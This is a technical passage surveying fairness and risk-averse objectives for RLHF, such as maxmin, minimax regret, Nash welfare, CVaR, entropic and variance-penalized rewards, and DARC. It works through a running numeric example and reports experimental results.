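Their approach could still reduce the computation needed for maxmin training. A trainer can sample responses from the reference policy, score them with every group's reward model, find the group weights that minimize D on those scores, and train the language model once with those weights. This avoids alternating between groups during training, which Huang and colleagues warn is not guaranteed to converge in the constrained version of the problem. But the estimate of D is likely to be poor when β is small, because D then depends mostly on a few high-reward responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

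### What the experiments showed

The 2024 experiments of Chakraborty and colleagues used models far weaker than today's. In the smaller experiment, GPT-2 wrote movie reviews. One simulated group, with 80% of the preference data, wanted positive reviews, and the other wanted short ones. Pooled RLHF produced reviews that were very positive but too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. These preferences barely conflict, since a short, positive review satisfies both groups. The experiment therefore shows that pooled training can fail to provide something a minority wants even when the majority would lose little by it, but it doesn't test how maxmin divides the losses when the groups' preferences seriously conflict.

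The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. The raters formed three pairs of groups with opposite instructions. In the first pair, one group wanted answers for an elementary school student and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student could follow. The second pair split between concise and very informative answers, and the third between friendly and unfriendly ones. Each group had 30 raters for training and 10 for testing. The clustering step sorted all of them correctly after four rounds.

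On the first pair, Chakraborty and colleagues also varied the group sizes and measured how often a pooled reward model predicted each group's choices. Its accuracy on the minority fell from 70.4% with equal groups to 48.8% at two to one and 42.0% at ten to one, so most of the drop had occurred by two to one. Accuracy below 50% makes sense when the groups want opposite things, because a model that learns the majority's preferences will predict the opposite of what the minority chooses.

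GPT-4 then compared the trained policies with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, judging by each group's preferences. The policies' win rates, in percent, were:

| Training | Simple | Expert | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Pooled, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

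Maxmin training produced win rates 10 to 15 points higher than ten-to-one pooled training for the three minority groups, without lowering win rates for the majorities. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so no single difference is convincing, though all three minority differences are in the same direction.

The comparison with equal groups is fairer, because the maxmin reward models also learned from equal groups. In that comparison, maxmin's advantage for the same three groups is 2 to 8 points. Balancing the data alone accounted for between about half and four-fifths of the gain over ten-to-one training. One policy also beat the original model with both the friendly and the unfriendly group, which is odd. The judge was presumably also rewarding some general quality, which would make the conflict between the groups milder than their instructions suggest.

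Wang, Gui and colleagues also ran MaxMin-RLHF in their Qwen experiment, with helpfulness, harmlessness and humor in place of rater groups. If MaxMin-RLHF works as intended, its lowest win rate against the reference model across these objectives should be high. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1), it was 44.6%, about the same as the 44.8% for Reward Soups. With a stronger penalty (β = 0.5), it was 46.1%, compared with 50.0% for Reward Soups and 53.1% for Wang, Gui and colleagues' own method. In both settings, MaxMin-RLHF did worst on helpfulness, where it lost to the untrained reference model.

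The method did badly on the lowest win rate, the quantity that motivates it. However, a competitor ran this test with off-the-shelf reward models, and a policy can raise the lowest reward without raising the lowest win rate. A plausible reason for the poor result is that maxmin depends on each reward model separately, whereas averaging reduces the effect of a bad one.

### Group robust preference optimization

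The same idea works without separate reward models. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the minimum to DPO and train the policy to reduce the highest loss of any group:

min_π max_i L_DPO(π, D_i),

where D_i holds the comparisons from group i. (They abbreviate the method GRPO, which is also the abbreviation of group relative policy optimization, an unrelated and better-known algorithm.)

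Ramesh and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it samples a comparison from one group, multiplies that group's weight by an exponential of the loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the policy in proportion to the group's new weight. Both the loss and the update include a correction for the group's share of the data. Groups with high accumulated losses gain influence gradually, whereas MaxMin-RLHF switches abruptly from one group to another. Ramesh and colleagues prove that an equilibrium between the policy and the weights exists for a simple class of models. On opinion data from around the world, the method improved results for the worst-performing groups and reduced differences in loss between groups.

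Unlike in MaxMin-RLHF, the prompt in this setup includes the user's group, so the policy can give P to group A and S to group B instead of compromising. Ramesh and colleagues note that the ideal policy is then the same as in ordinary training. The group weights help when some groups have little data or preferences that are harder to learn, but they don't resolve a conflict over one shared answer.

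Measuring disadvantage by loss also means that a group whose raters choose at random will keep getting more weight, even though there is nothing useful to learn from it. No policy can get that group's average loss below log 2, or about 0.69, whereas a group whose members consistently prefer one response by 5 points can have a loss of about 0.04.

### Comparing each group with its own best outcome

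Minimax regret measures how badly off a group is by its regret instead of its reward. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the regret of a policy under a reward function as the highest value any policy could achieve under that function minus the value this policy achieves. The objective is to minimize the largest regret. Chakraborty and colleagues' alignment gap is a regret in this sense, although their algorithm maximizes the lowest reward.

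In the running example, group A's best possible reward is 8 and group B's is 9. The regrets, with group A's first, are (0, 8) for P, (3, 3) for Q, (4, 5) for R and (6, 0) for S. Always answering with Q gives both groups a regret of 3, and no mixture makes the larger of the two regrets smaller. Maxmin requires occasionally answering with P, which would reduce group A's regret to 2.6 but raise group B's to 3.6.

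With a KL penalty, regret has a neat form. Substituting the closed-form solution gives

F_i(π_i) − F_i(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π_i),

so minimax regret looks for the policy whose greatest divergence from any group's ideal policy is smallest. Wang, Gui and colleagues in effect use this objective. Before taking the minimum, they subtract β · log E_{y∼π_ref}[exp(r_i/β)] from each reward, which is exactly the best value of F_i for that prompt. They present this as a way to put rewards on a shared scale, but it turns maxmin into minimax regret.

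In a test on positive and short movie reviews with Llama 3.2-3B, the learned weights were 0.386 on positivity and 0.614 on brevity. These weights did better on the objective than six evenly spaced alternatives from 0 to 1. With two groups, using regret rules out giving one group all the weight unless their ideal policies coincide, because a policy trained only for one group leaves that group with no regret, so that group can't be the worst off. The result is therefore not further evidence against the claim that one group gets all the weight.

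*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) compared the two criteria as ways of choosing which questions to ask people about their preferences. Each did better by its own measure, and minimax regret took more computation. Regret also depends on which options are available, so a regret guarantee for one set of options doesn't generally hold for another (*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, 2026). In the running example, adding a response that scored 12 with group A and 0 with group B would raise group A's regret under Q from 3 to 7, even though group A's reward under Q would stay the same.

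### Between the average and the minimum

Several rules favor badly served groups without ignoring everyone else. One maximizes the product of the groups' average rewards, which economists call Nash welfare. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* illustrates it with two equal parties and three options, which one party values at 1, 1/2 and 0 and the other at 0, 1/2 and 1. Pooled comparisons leave the options tied, but Nash welfare and maxmin both select the middle one when applied to single responses. When they are applied to the whole policy, a coin flip between the two extreme options also gives each party 1/2 on average, so both rules score it the same as the middle option.

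A generalized mean covers the whole range with one parameter p:

M_p = (Σ w_i u_i^p)^(1/p),

where u_i is group i's average reward. Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026), in *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits*, explain that p = 1 gives the average, p = 0 gives Nash welfare (as a limit), and very negative values of p approach the minimum. The rewards can't be negative, which is a real restriction for reward models with an arbitrary zero point. Without a KL penalty and with population weights of 80% and 20%, the best policies in the running example use only P and Q:

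| Objective | Share of P | Share of Q | Group A's average | Group B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Nash welfare (p = 0) | 63% | 37% | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| p = −1 | 40% | 60% | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| p = −5 | 22% | 78% | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Maxmin | 12.5% | 87.5% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Minimax regret | 0% | 100% | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The population weights matter a great deal in the middle of the range. If both groups count equally, Nash welfare always selects Q.

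Moving toward the minimum can make learning harder. Sarkar and colleagues study a learner who picks options over T rounds, where rewards depend on d features. Their bound on the learner's shortfall shrinks as d/√T for p ≥ 0. For negative p, the bound is larger by a factor of d^(|p|/2) · max(1, |p|). This is consistent with the finding in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* that the average, Nash and worst-off objectives improve at the same rate with more data, because guarantees with the same rate can still differ by a large constant factor.

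In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the same family of rules to decide whose feedback to collect. An AI model guesses most people's preferences, and they spend a limited budget on true labels where these most improve welfare, defined as how accurately the training labels represent each person. With p = −5 and double weight on a chosen group, collecting true labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average preference prediction between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. The people were simulated, but the approach addresses bad service caused by the trainer knowing too little about some users, which policy training can't fix.

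The Gini welfare function sorts the groups from worst off to best off and gives them decreasing weights. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prefer it to maxmin, which they criticize as inefficient. For example, maxmin gives the same score to rewards of (5, 5) and (5, 9) for two groups, while any positive weight on the better-off group gives (5, 9) a higher score. In the running example, the Gini rule selects Q if the worse-off group's weight is between 1/2 and 5/8. Above 5/8, it selects the same mixture of P and Q as maxmin.

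Siddique and colleagues prove that policies that are optimal under rules of this kind also maximize some fixed weighted sum of the rewards. For the maxmin policy, the weights are 5/8 and 3/8. They also show that random policies can be fairer than deterministic ones, which is why the maxmin policy produces P one time in eight.

There is less evidence from language models. *GTAlign* (2025) trained assistants with several ways of combining the user's welfare with the assistant's, and a product-type formula achieved the highest social welfare, with an average improvement of 7.2%. The result is weak evidence about groups of raters because the only two parties were the user and the assistant.

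### When one group sets the policy for everyone

Maxmin is most vulnerable to a group that scores everything low. Add a group C to the running example, with scores of 0 for P, 0.1 for Q, 0.3 for R and 0.2 for S. Group C hardly cares which response it gets, and it might be 1% of the population. But it is the worst off under every policy, so without a KL penalty the maxmin policy always produces R. Compared with the mixture of P and Q, this raises group C's reward by about 0.2 and lowers those of groups A and B by about 1.4 each. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the differences between group C's scores are too small to justify moving away from the reference policy, so training barely improves any group's reward.

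An egalitarian can accept this outcome if group C's users are so badly served that a gain of 0.2 matters more than anything else. But their low scores might only mean that they rate harshly, or that their reward model has a different zero point. Wang, Gui and colleagues normalize rewards because a group whose reward is lower than the others' for every response would otherwise largely determine the policy.

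Errors in the reward models have a similar effect. PPO gives the most weight to the group with the lowest predicted reward, which may be the group whose model is most wrong. Models for small groups are especially likely to be wrong because they have the least data. Dividing raters into more groups increases the chance that at least one will have an unusually low score, so the trainer's choice of groups can matter as much as the objective.

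Minimax regret addresses the harsh-rater problem. Group C can never lose more than 0.3 compared with its favorite response, so it doesn't affect the minimax-regret policy, which produces Q again. However, regret is sensitive to the size of reward differences. If group B's scores were twice as large, the policy would produce S a third of the time. Exaggerated rewards therefore give a group influence under minimax regret, as low rewards do under maxmin.

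Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing for the worst case may be too conservative and may lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between it and ordinary training. Another compromise is to maximize the average while guaranteeing every group a minimum improvement over the reference policy. Huang and colleagues use constraints of this form for safety, and adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't affect these constraints. Suppose the policy in the running example must give groups A and B at least the average rewards they would get if the four responses were equally likely. The best policy then produces P one time in five and Q otherwise, which gives group A 5.6 and group B 5. If group C gets the same guarantee, an average of at least 0.15, the best policy produces R about 29% of the time, and group A's average falls to about 5. That is still better for groups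 A and B than maxmin, which gives each of them 4.

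## Protecting the lower tail of the reward distribution

Risk-averse objectives lie between maximizing the average and maximizing the minimum. They count low rewards more heavily than high ones, so a response that some raters find very bad may not rank first even if it has the highest average.

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an answer these objectives are meant to avoid. A user asked whether the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, is a violation against the American people. One answer argued forcefully that it is, and five raters scored it 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4 out of 10. The rater who gave it a 1 objected that it presented a contested political position as fact. Another answer explained the agency's legal basis and acknowledged the debate, and it scored 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7. Its average is also higher (7.2 against 5.0), so an accurate average would be enough to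 select it. Risk aversion changes the choice only when the polarizing answer has the higher average, as P does in the running example.

One argument for changing the choice in such cases is that a score of 1 may mean an answer was irritating or dangerous, and the average treats both alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that a wide spread suggests people's judgments depended on information the reward model doesn't have, which is a reason to be careful about the response. The utilitarian argument for using the average still counts against the change.

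### Quantiles, tail averages and the entropic value

The simplest risk-averse score is a low quantile. The α-quantile of a response is the lowest score z such that at least a fraction α of raters score the response at z or below. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score among the worst-off fraction α of raters. The entropic value, −(1/θ) · log Σ w_i exp(−θ r_i), uses every rater's score but gives low scores more influence as θ grows. For the four responses, these are:

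| Response | Mean | 10% quantile | 25% quantile | CVaR, worst 20% | CVaR, worst 50% | Entropic, θ = 0.1 | Entropic, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6.6 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 5.2 | 6.15 | 2.61 |
| Q | 5.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.19 | 5.14 |
| R | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| S | 3.4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.06 | 2.22 |

The quantile's ranking of P and Q depends on the cutoff. The 10% quantile puts Q first, but the 25% quantile puts P first because group B is only 20% of raters. The 25% quantile of P would still be 8 even if group B's score fell from 1 to −100. With ten score levels, a quantile can also take only ten values, so the reward is coarse unless the trainer interpolates.

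CVaR doesn't ignore what lies below the cutoff. The worst-off half of P's raters consists of all of group B and 30 percentage points of group A, so the CVaR is (0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 8)/0.5 = 5.2. P comes first when α is above about 47%, and Q comes first below that. Papers often define CVaR as the average of all scores at or below the quantile, which is correct for continuous distributions but not for a few large groups. P's 50% quantile is 8, so that definition would average over everyone and give 6.6. A formula that works in both cases is

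CVaR_α = max_η { η − (1/α) · E[max(η − r, 0)] },

where η acts as an adjustable cutoff and the second term penalizes scores below it.

The entropic value changes more smoothly. P has the highest value up to θ ≈ 0.28, and Q has the highest above that. When the policy is trained on the entropic value with θ = 1, β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, it produces Q 69% of the time, R 22%, P 5% and S 4%, which is close to the result of training on the minimum.

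Ranking responses by entropic value gives the same order as ranking them by the average of the utility −exp(−θ r_i), which has what economists call constant absolute risk aversion. A risk-averse trainer can therefore be a kind of utilitarian who thinks that raising a rater's reward from 1 to 2 matters more than raising it from 7 to 8. It matters 1.8 times as much when θ = 0.1, and about 400 times as much when θ = 1. Those who defend the average reward have to argue that the reward measures how much people gain or lose, but anyone who uses the entropic value has to justify a particular θ. The effect of a given θ also depends on the reward scale, because doubling all rewards changes the ranking in the same way as doubling θ.

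Unlike the minimum, the entropic value depends on each group's size. If a group has share w_i and reward r_i, its scores can't bring a response's value below r_i, and the value can't exceed r_i + log(1/w_i)/θ. For a tiny group, this upper bound is well above r_i unless θ is large. Suppose group C, whose low scores made maxmin always choose R, makes up 1% of raters. At θ = 1, Q still ranks first, with an entropic value of 4.2 against 3.7 for R, but by θ = 2, R ranks above Q.

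### A worst case over reweighted raters

The entropic value can also be written as

min_q { Σ q_i r_i + (1/θ) · KL(q ‖ w) },

where q is any alternative set of group weights. As in maxmin, an adversary picks the weights that look worst, but here it pays for moving away from the actual population. Zou and colleagues use this identity to justify the entropic value as protection against the wrong mix of raters. The adversary's best choice is q_i ∝ w_i exp(−θ r_i). For P, it raises group B's weight from 20% to 33% when θ = 0.1, and to 99.6% when θ = 1.

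CVaR has a similar interpretation, but the adversary faces a hard limit instead of a penalty and can multiply any group's weight by at most 1/α. With α = 50%, it can double group B's weight to 40%, and P's average reward is then 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2, as before.

This adversary is stronger than maxmin's in one respect, because it can change the weights with each response. When θ = 1, it puts almost all the weight on group B's score for P and most of the weight on group A's score for Q. No actual population has both sets of weights, so the entropic value is more cautious than it needs to be to guard against one unknown mix of users.

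### Distributional preference learning

The quantile can be used even when nobody knows which rater made which comparison. Distributional preference learning, the 2023 method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, trains the mean-and-variance and categorical models described earlier. If a rater preferred response a to response b, the mean-and-variance loss is

−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each response's predicted scores, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A large σ pulls the predicted probability toward 50%, so the model learns a large σ for responses whose comparisons come out inconsistently. The categorical loss, with ten score levels, is −log of the probability that a score drawn for a is higher than a score drawn for b, with a tie counting as half.

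Comparisons give only indirect evidence about the spread. The first loss depends only on the sum of the two variances, so a single pair of responses isn't enough to tell which one is controversial. Both losses also draw the two scores independently, as if different people had judged each response. In the running example, group A prefers P to S and group B prefers S to P, so P wins about 80% of comparisons. Drawing the scores independently from the correct distributions would give P only 64%. The correct distributions therefore don't fit the data best, and training will distort them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses a related problem, that the data don't determine a unique distribution, by adding two coarse anchor labels.

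To make the model cautious, Siththaranjan and colleagues score each response by the 0.01 quantile of its predicted reward distribution, the value that only 1% of the distribution falls below. For a normal distribution, this is μ − 2.33σ. In the running example, it is about 0.1 for P and 4.3 for Q.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others chose the more harmless one. The prompts originally revealed which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B reward models and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. They also measured how often each model's scores matched human raters' choices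 of the more helpful response to ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Score used | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both kinds of label | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, both | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
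| Mean-and-variance, both | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, both | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, both | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse categorical model scored the harmful answer higher in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, but lost two points of helpfulness accuracy. The improvement comes from scoring with the quantile, because the same model did worse than the standard one when scored by its mean. The risk-averse mean-and-variance model made only nine fewer errors than the standard model, a difference that could be due to chance.

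One pair of responses shows why using a low quantile helps. The prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model predicted a higher mean reward for the harmful answer than for the refusal. It also predicted a higher variance, since a helpfulness rater would like the harmful answer and a harmlessness rater would not. As a result, the harmful answer's low quantile was below the refusal's.

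The model's output also showed that the labels followed two standards. Responses explained 89% of the variance in scores when the mean-and-variance model was trained on helpfulness labels alone and 77% when it was trained on harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% when it was trained on both.

The disagreement in this test was between two labeling instructions, one of which was about safety, so scoring answers cautiously also favored safer ones. When groups of people simply want different things, using the low quantile might rule out an answer that is valuable to a minority. The test also only ranked existing pairs of answers, without training a policy on the quantile. Training would push a policy toward responses to which the reward model mistakenly gives a narrow spread.

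### Reranking finished answers with DARC

DARC applies the entropic value without training. The language model writes several candidate answers, and the system picks the one with the highest entropic value. (The degree of risk aversion, θ here, is β in the paper.) Zou and colleagues test two additions to this rule.

The first is a risk budget. An answer's risk premium is its mean reward minus its entropic value, and the system considers only answers whose premium is at most τ, unless no answer qualifies. When θ = 0.1, P's premium is 0.45 and Q's is 0.01, so a budget of τ = 0.2 would rule out P even though P has the higher entropic value. By default, τ is the 25th percentile of the premiums of a prompt's candidate answers, so about a quarter of them qualify.

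The second addition is a tie-breaking rule. The system picks the answer with the smallest standard deviation among all answers whose entropic value is within ε of the best. A small ε is sensible because it gives up little value. With a large ε, the system can pick an answer that everyone likes less. In the running example with θ = 1, it picks R over Q for any ε above 1.14. The default is 0.25.

An assistant rarely has several people's ratings of each candidate answer when it has to respond, so by default the system estimates disagreement from rewordings. It creates eight versions of each answer with the same meaning, scores them with one reward model, and treats the variation in scores as disagreement. This variation only partly matches human disagreement. The extra scoring adds about 2% to the response time.

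With θ = 1, this comes close to judging each answer by its worst rewording. For nine scores (the original and eight rewordings), the entropic value is at most log 9, or 2.2 points, above the lowest score. By comparison, on MT-Bench prompts answered by Llama 3.1 8B, the scores of the baseline's chosen answers had an average standard deviation of 6.5 points.

Zou and colleagues then had five people rate each selected answer from 0 to 10. All methods chose from the same candidates, and the baseline picked the answer with the highest mean reward. The last column gives the average rating over the worst 10% of prompts.

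| Selection rule | Mean rating | Spread among raters | Worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean reward | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| Highest entropic value | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| With risk budget | 7.83 | 0.58 | 7.46 |
| With tie-breaking | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |

The gains were largest where raters disagreed most about the baseline's answer. In the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement, tie-breaking raised the mean rating by 0.13, and most comparisons were ties. In the fifth with the most disagreement, it raised the mean rating by 1.04 and won 51 comparisons out of 100, with 45 ties. Almost any replacement answer would likely reduce the spread somewhat on those prompts, because they were selected for their controversial baseline answers.

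The rise in the mean rating is surprising, because an objective that gives up some average reward to protect the lower tail shouldn't raise the average if the reward is accurate. In the automated test, the mean reward fell slightly, from 4.53 to 4.46 for the tie-breaking rule with Llama's answers, while people's ratings rose. The headline ratings match those in an ablation for selection by rewordings, so the system evidently chose these answers by a reward model's scores and not by people's. Most likely, the baseline chose answers that the reward model overrated, and DARC avoided some of them. Avoiding overrated answers is useful, but it isn't the same as protecting people with unusual preferences.

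Two comparisons help separate these effects. Caution, a competing method that penalizes atypical answers and ignores disagreement, had a mean rating of 7.82 and a spread of 0.61, about the same as plain entropic selection, but it scored lower on the worst prompts (7.15). When Zou and colleagues added tie-breaking to a model trained with a version of DPO that allows for mislabeled preferences, the mean barely changed (8.17 to 8.15), but the spread fell from 0.69 to 0.58 and the average over the worst prompts rose from 7.20 to 7.60. This second result looks more like the risk aversion the theory describes.

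The raters mostly agreed to begin with. A spread of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 10 is small compared with 2.8 for P, so the test doesn't show what DARC would do when groups want opposite things.

### Tails over raters, prompts and sampled responses

Papers use "risk" for at least three kinds of variation in reward: across raters for a fixed response, across the responses a policy produces for a fixed prompt, and across prompts. For example, the average reward over the worst 10% of prompts is a CVaR, but it isn't the average over the worst-off raters.

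Protecting one tail may leave another unprotected. A policy that always answers with P has no risk over sampled responses, because every response has the same average reward of 6.6, but a fifth of raters score each response at 1. Conversely, a policy that answers a hard medical question badly could have low rewards in the tail over prompts even if all raters agree about every answer.

Two methods fine-tune language models on CVaR, but both use a single reward for each response, so their tails don't involve raters. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent rare toxic outputs, which an average over many harmless ones can obscure. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose how cautious the model should be.

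| Method | What varies in the tail |
|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | Raters, or the standards they apply |
| DARC, when choosing an answer | Raters, or rewordings in their place |
| DARC, in the reported worst 10% | Prompts |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Prompts and sampled responses together |
| Liu, Wu and colleagues | Sampled responses to each prompt |

### Fine-tuning on the worst outcomes

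Chaudhary and colleagues change one step of ordinary PPO training. The policy responds to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and the update uses only those with the lowest rewards. Doing this from the start would leave the policy with few successful responses to learn from, so training begins with the whole batch and gradually reduces it to the worst fraction α. The batch contains many prompts, so a response can be in the tail because the policy happened to sample a poor one or because the prompt was difficult.

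In one test, GPT-2 had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −0.44, compared with −1.16 for ordinary RLHF. Results varied a good deal across the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.51 and 0.37. Differences on two tests of avoiding toxic text were smaller but more consistent. Fluency fell slightly, with perplexity (which is lower when a model predicts sample text better) rising from 44.3 to 47.4. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J showed the same pattern in a single run.

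This method needs a new training run for each α. Liu, Wu and colleagues instead train one policy that takes α as an input, so that a medical service could set α low and a creative-writing tool could set it high. At each step they draw prompts and values of α, sample several responses to each prompt, and use the formula for CVaR with the adjustable cutoff η. They train a small network alongside the policy to predict η from the prompt and α. Another small network uses α to mix five sets of adjustments to the model's attention parameters, so that α affects the policy's behavior. These additions increase the model's size by about 1%.

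The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Training covered α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the test used the values in between. On Safe-RLHF, where the reward measures harmlessness, the CVaR results were as follows (higher is better):

| Policy | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy with adjustable α | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Separate policy for each tested α | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
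| Fixed policy trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Fixed policy trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |

The adjustable policy nearly matches separately trained ones, even at levels it never saw in training. The fixed policy trained at α = 0.1 also comes close, within 0.1 of the best result in every column, so on this task a trainer could use that most cautious policy and do without an adjustable α. The case for an adjustable α is better on movie reviews, where the cautious policy scored 0.79 at α = 0.8 and the adjustable one 0.90, though the standard deviations there were 0.20 or more. A language model acting as judge also rated the adjustable and separately trained policies about equally on most tests. Liu, Wu and colleagues had no human raters, and a reward for harmlessness alone doesn't measure how much usefulness a cautious policy gives up.

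Either training method could protect raters if the trainer gave each sampled response the score of one randomly drawn rater instead of one shared score. For a policy that always answers with P, the worst fifth of the scores would then all come from group B, and training would move the policy away from P. The tail would still include low scores caused by difficult prompts or unlucky samples as well as by dissatisfied raters, and a group that rates everything harshly would account for much of it.

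## Subtracting a penalty for variance

Quantiles, tail averages and the entropic value all need some knowledge of who gives a response low scores, or how low. A variance-penalized objective needs only two numbers per response, the mean and the spread of its rater rewards. It comes in two forms:

mean − λ · (standard deviation), or mean − λ · (variance),

where λ ≥ 0 is the trainer's choice. A mean-and-variance reward model outputs exactly what these formulas require. In the running example they give:

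| Response | SD, λ = 0.5 | SD, λ = 1 | SD, λ = 4 | Variance, λ = 0.1 | Variance, λ = 0.5 | Variance, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.2 | 3.8 | −4.6 | 5.82 | 2.68 | −71.8 |
| Q | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 5.18 | 5.12 | 3.6 |
| R | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| S | 2.0 | 0.6 | −7.8 | 2.62 | −0.52 | −75.0 |

With a standard deviation penalty, P scores highest when λ is below 0.58, Q when it is between 0.58 and 3, and R when it is above 3. With a variance penalty, the thresholds are 0.18 and 7.5. It is strange that R ever scores highest, because both groups prefer Q to R. None of the three arguments that lead to these formulas supports that result.

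### A lower bound on an uncertain average

Suppose n randomly chosen people rate each of K responses on a scale from a to b. Zou and colleagues use a standard concentration inequality to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every response's true mean is at least

μ̂ − σ̂ · √(2 log(2K/δ)/n) − 7(b − a) · log(2K/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where μ̂ and σ̂ are the sample mean and standard deviation. The last term is the same for every response. Choosing the response with the highest lower bound therefore means maximizing μ̂ − λσ̂, with λ = √(2 log(2K/δ)/n).

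For four responses and 95% confidence, λ is 1.42 with five ratings per response and drops below 0.58 with thirty. If the sample figures match the true ones, these values of λ lead to choosing Q with five ratings and P with thirty or more. With five ratings, the guarantee is uninformative because its last term is about 30 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Zou and colleagues don't claim that the constants are tight, and they use the bound only to motivate the form of the rule.

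The penalty guards against misjudging the average, so it shrinks toward zero as ratings accumulate. If we know that P averages exactly 6.6, this argument gives us no reason to care that group B dislikes it. Zou and colleagues acknowledge the difference between uncertainty about the average and disagreement among raters, but think the same formula can also demote controversial responses.

### A worst case over nearby populations

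A second argument does concern disagreement. As with the entropic value, an adversary replaces the population weights w_i with other weights q_i, but now the limit on its choice is a chi-squared distance:

Σ (q_i − w_i)² / w_i ≤ ρ.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the worst average the adversary can produce is at least the mean minus √ρ standard deviations. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the mirror-image bound for losses. Writing λ for √ρ, the weights that reach the bound are

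q_i = w_i · (1 − λ(r_i − mean)/SD).

For P at λ = 0.5, the weights are 60% for group A and 40% for group B, and the weighted average is 5.2, as in the table. But weights can't be negative, so the formula is exact only if no reward exceeds the mean by more than SD/λ. *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018) has an equivalent condition.

Q violates this condition above λ = 0.5. At λ = 3, its score of 4.0 corresponds to a weight of 2 on group A and −1 on group B, which no real population can have. Q's lowest score on a real population is 5, when everyone is in group A. If the adversary can choose only real populations, Q wins at every λ above 0.57 and R never wins.

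Zou and colleagues' own condition implies that rewards far above the mean cause the gap between the formula and the true worst case. They instead attribute the gap to outliers far below the mean and treat it as harmless extra caution. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) notes more generally that the true worst case penalizes only downside risk, whereas a direct variance penalty is not a coherent risk measure. Coherence requires, among other things, that a better outcome never score lower. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) recommends the worst-case form because it is easier to optimize.

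### An approximation to the entropic value

The variance form also comes from expanding the entropic value. Write each reward as r_i = μ + d_i, where the deviations d_i average to zero. Then

−(1/θ) · log E[exp(−θr)] = μ − (1/θ) · log E[exp(−θd)].

When θd is small, exp(−θd) is about 1 − θd + θ²d²/2, and its average is 1 + θ²σ²/2. Since log(1 + u) is about u for small u, the entropic value is approximately

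μ − (θ/2) · σ²,

so λ = θ/2. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the terms that follow. The next is θ²κ₃/6, where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation. All the later terms vanish for a normal distribution, which makes the approximation exact in that case.

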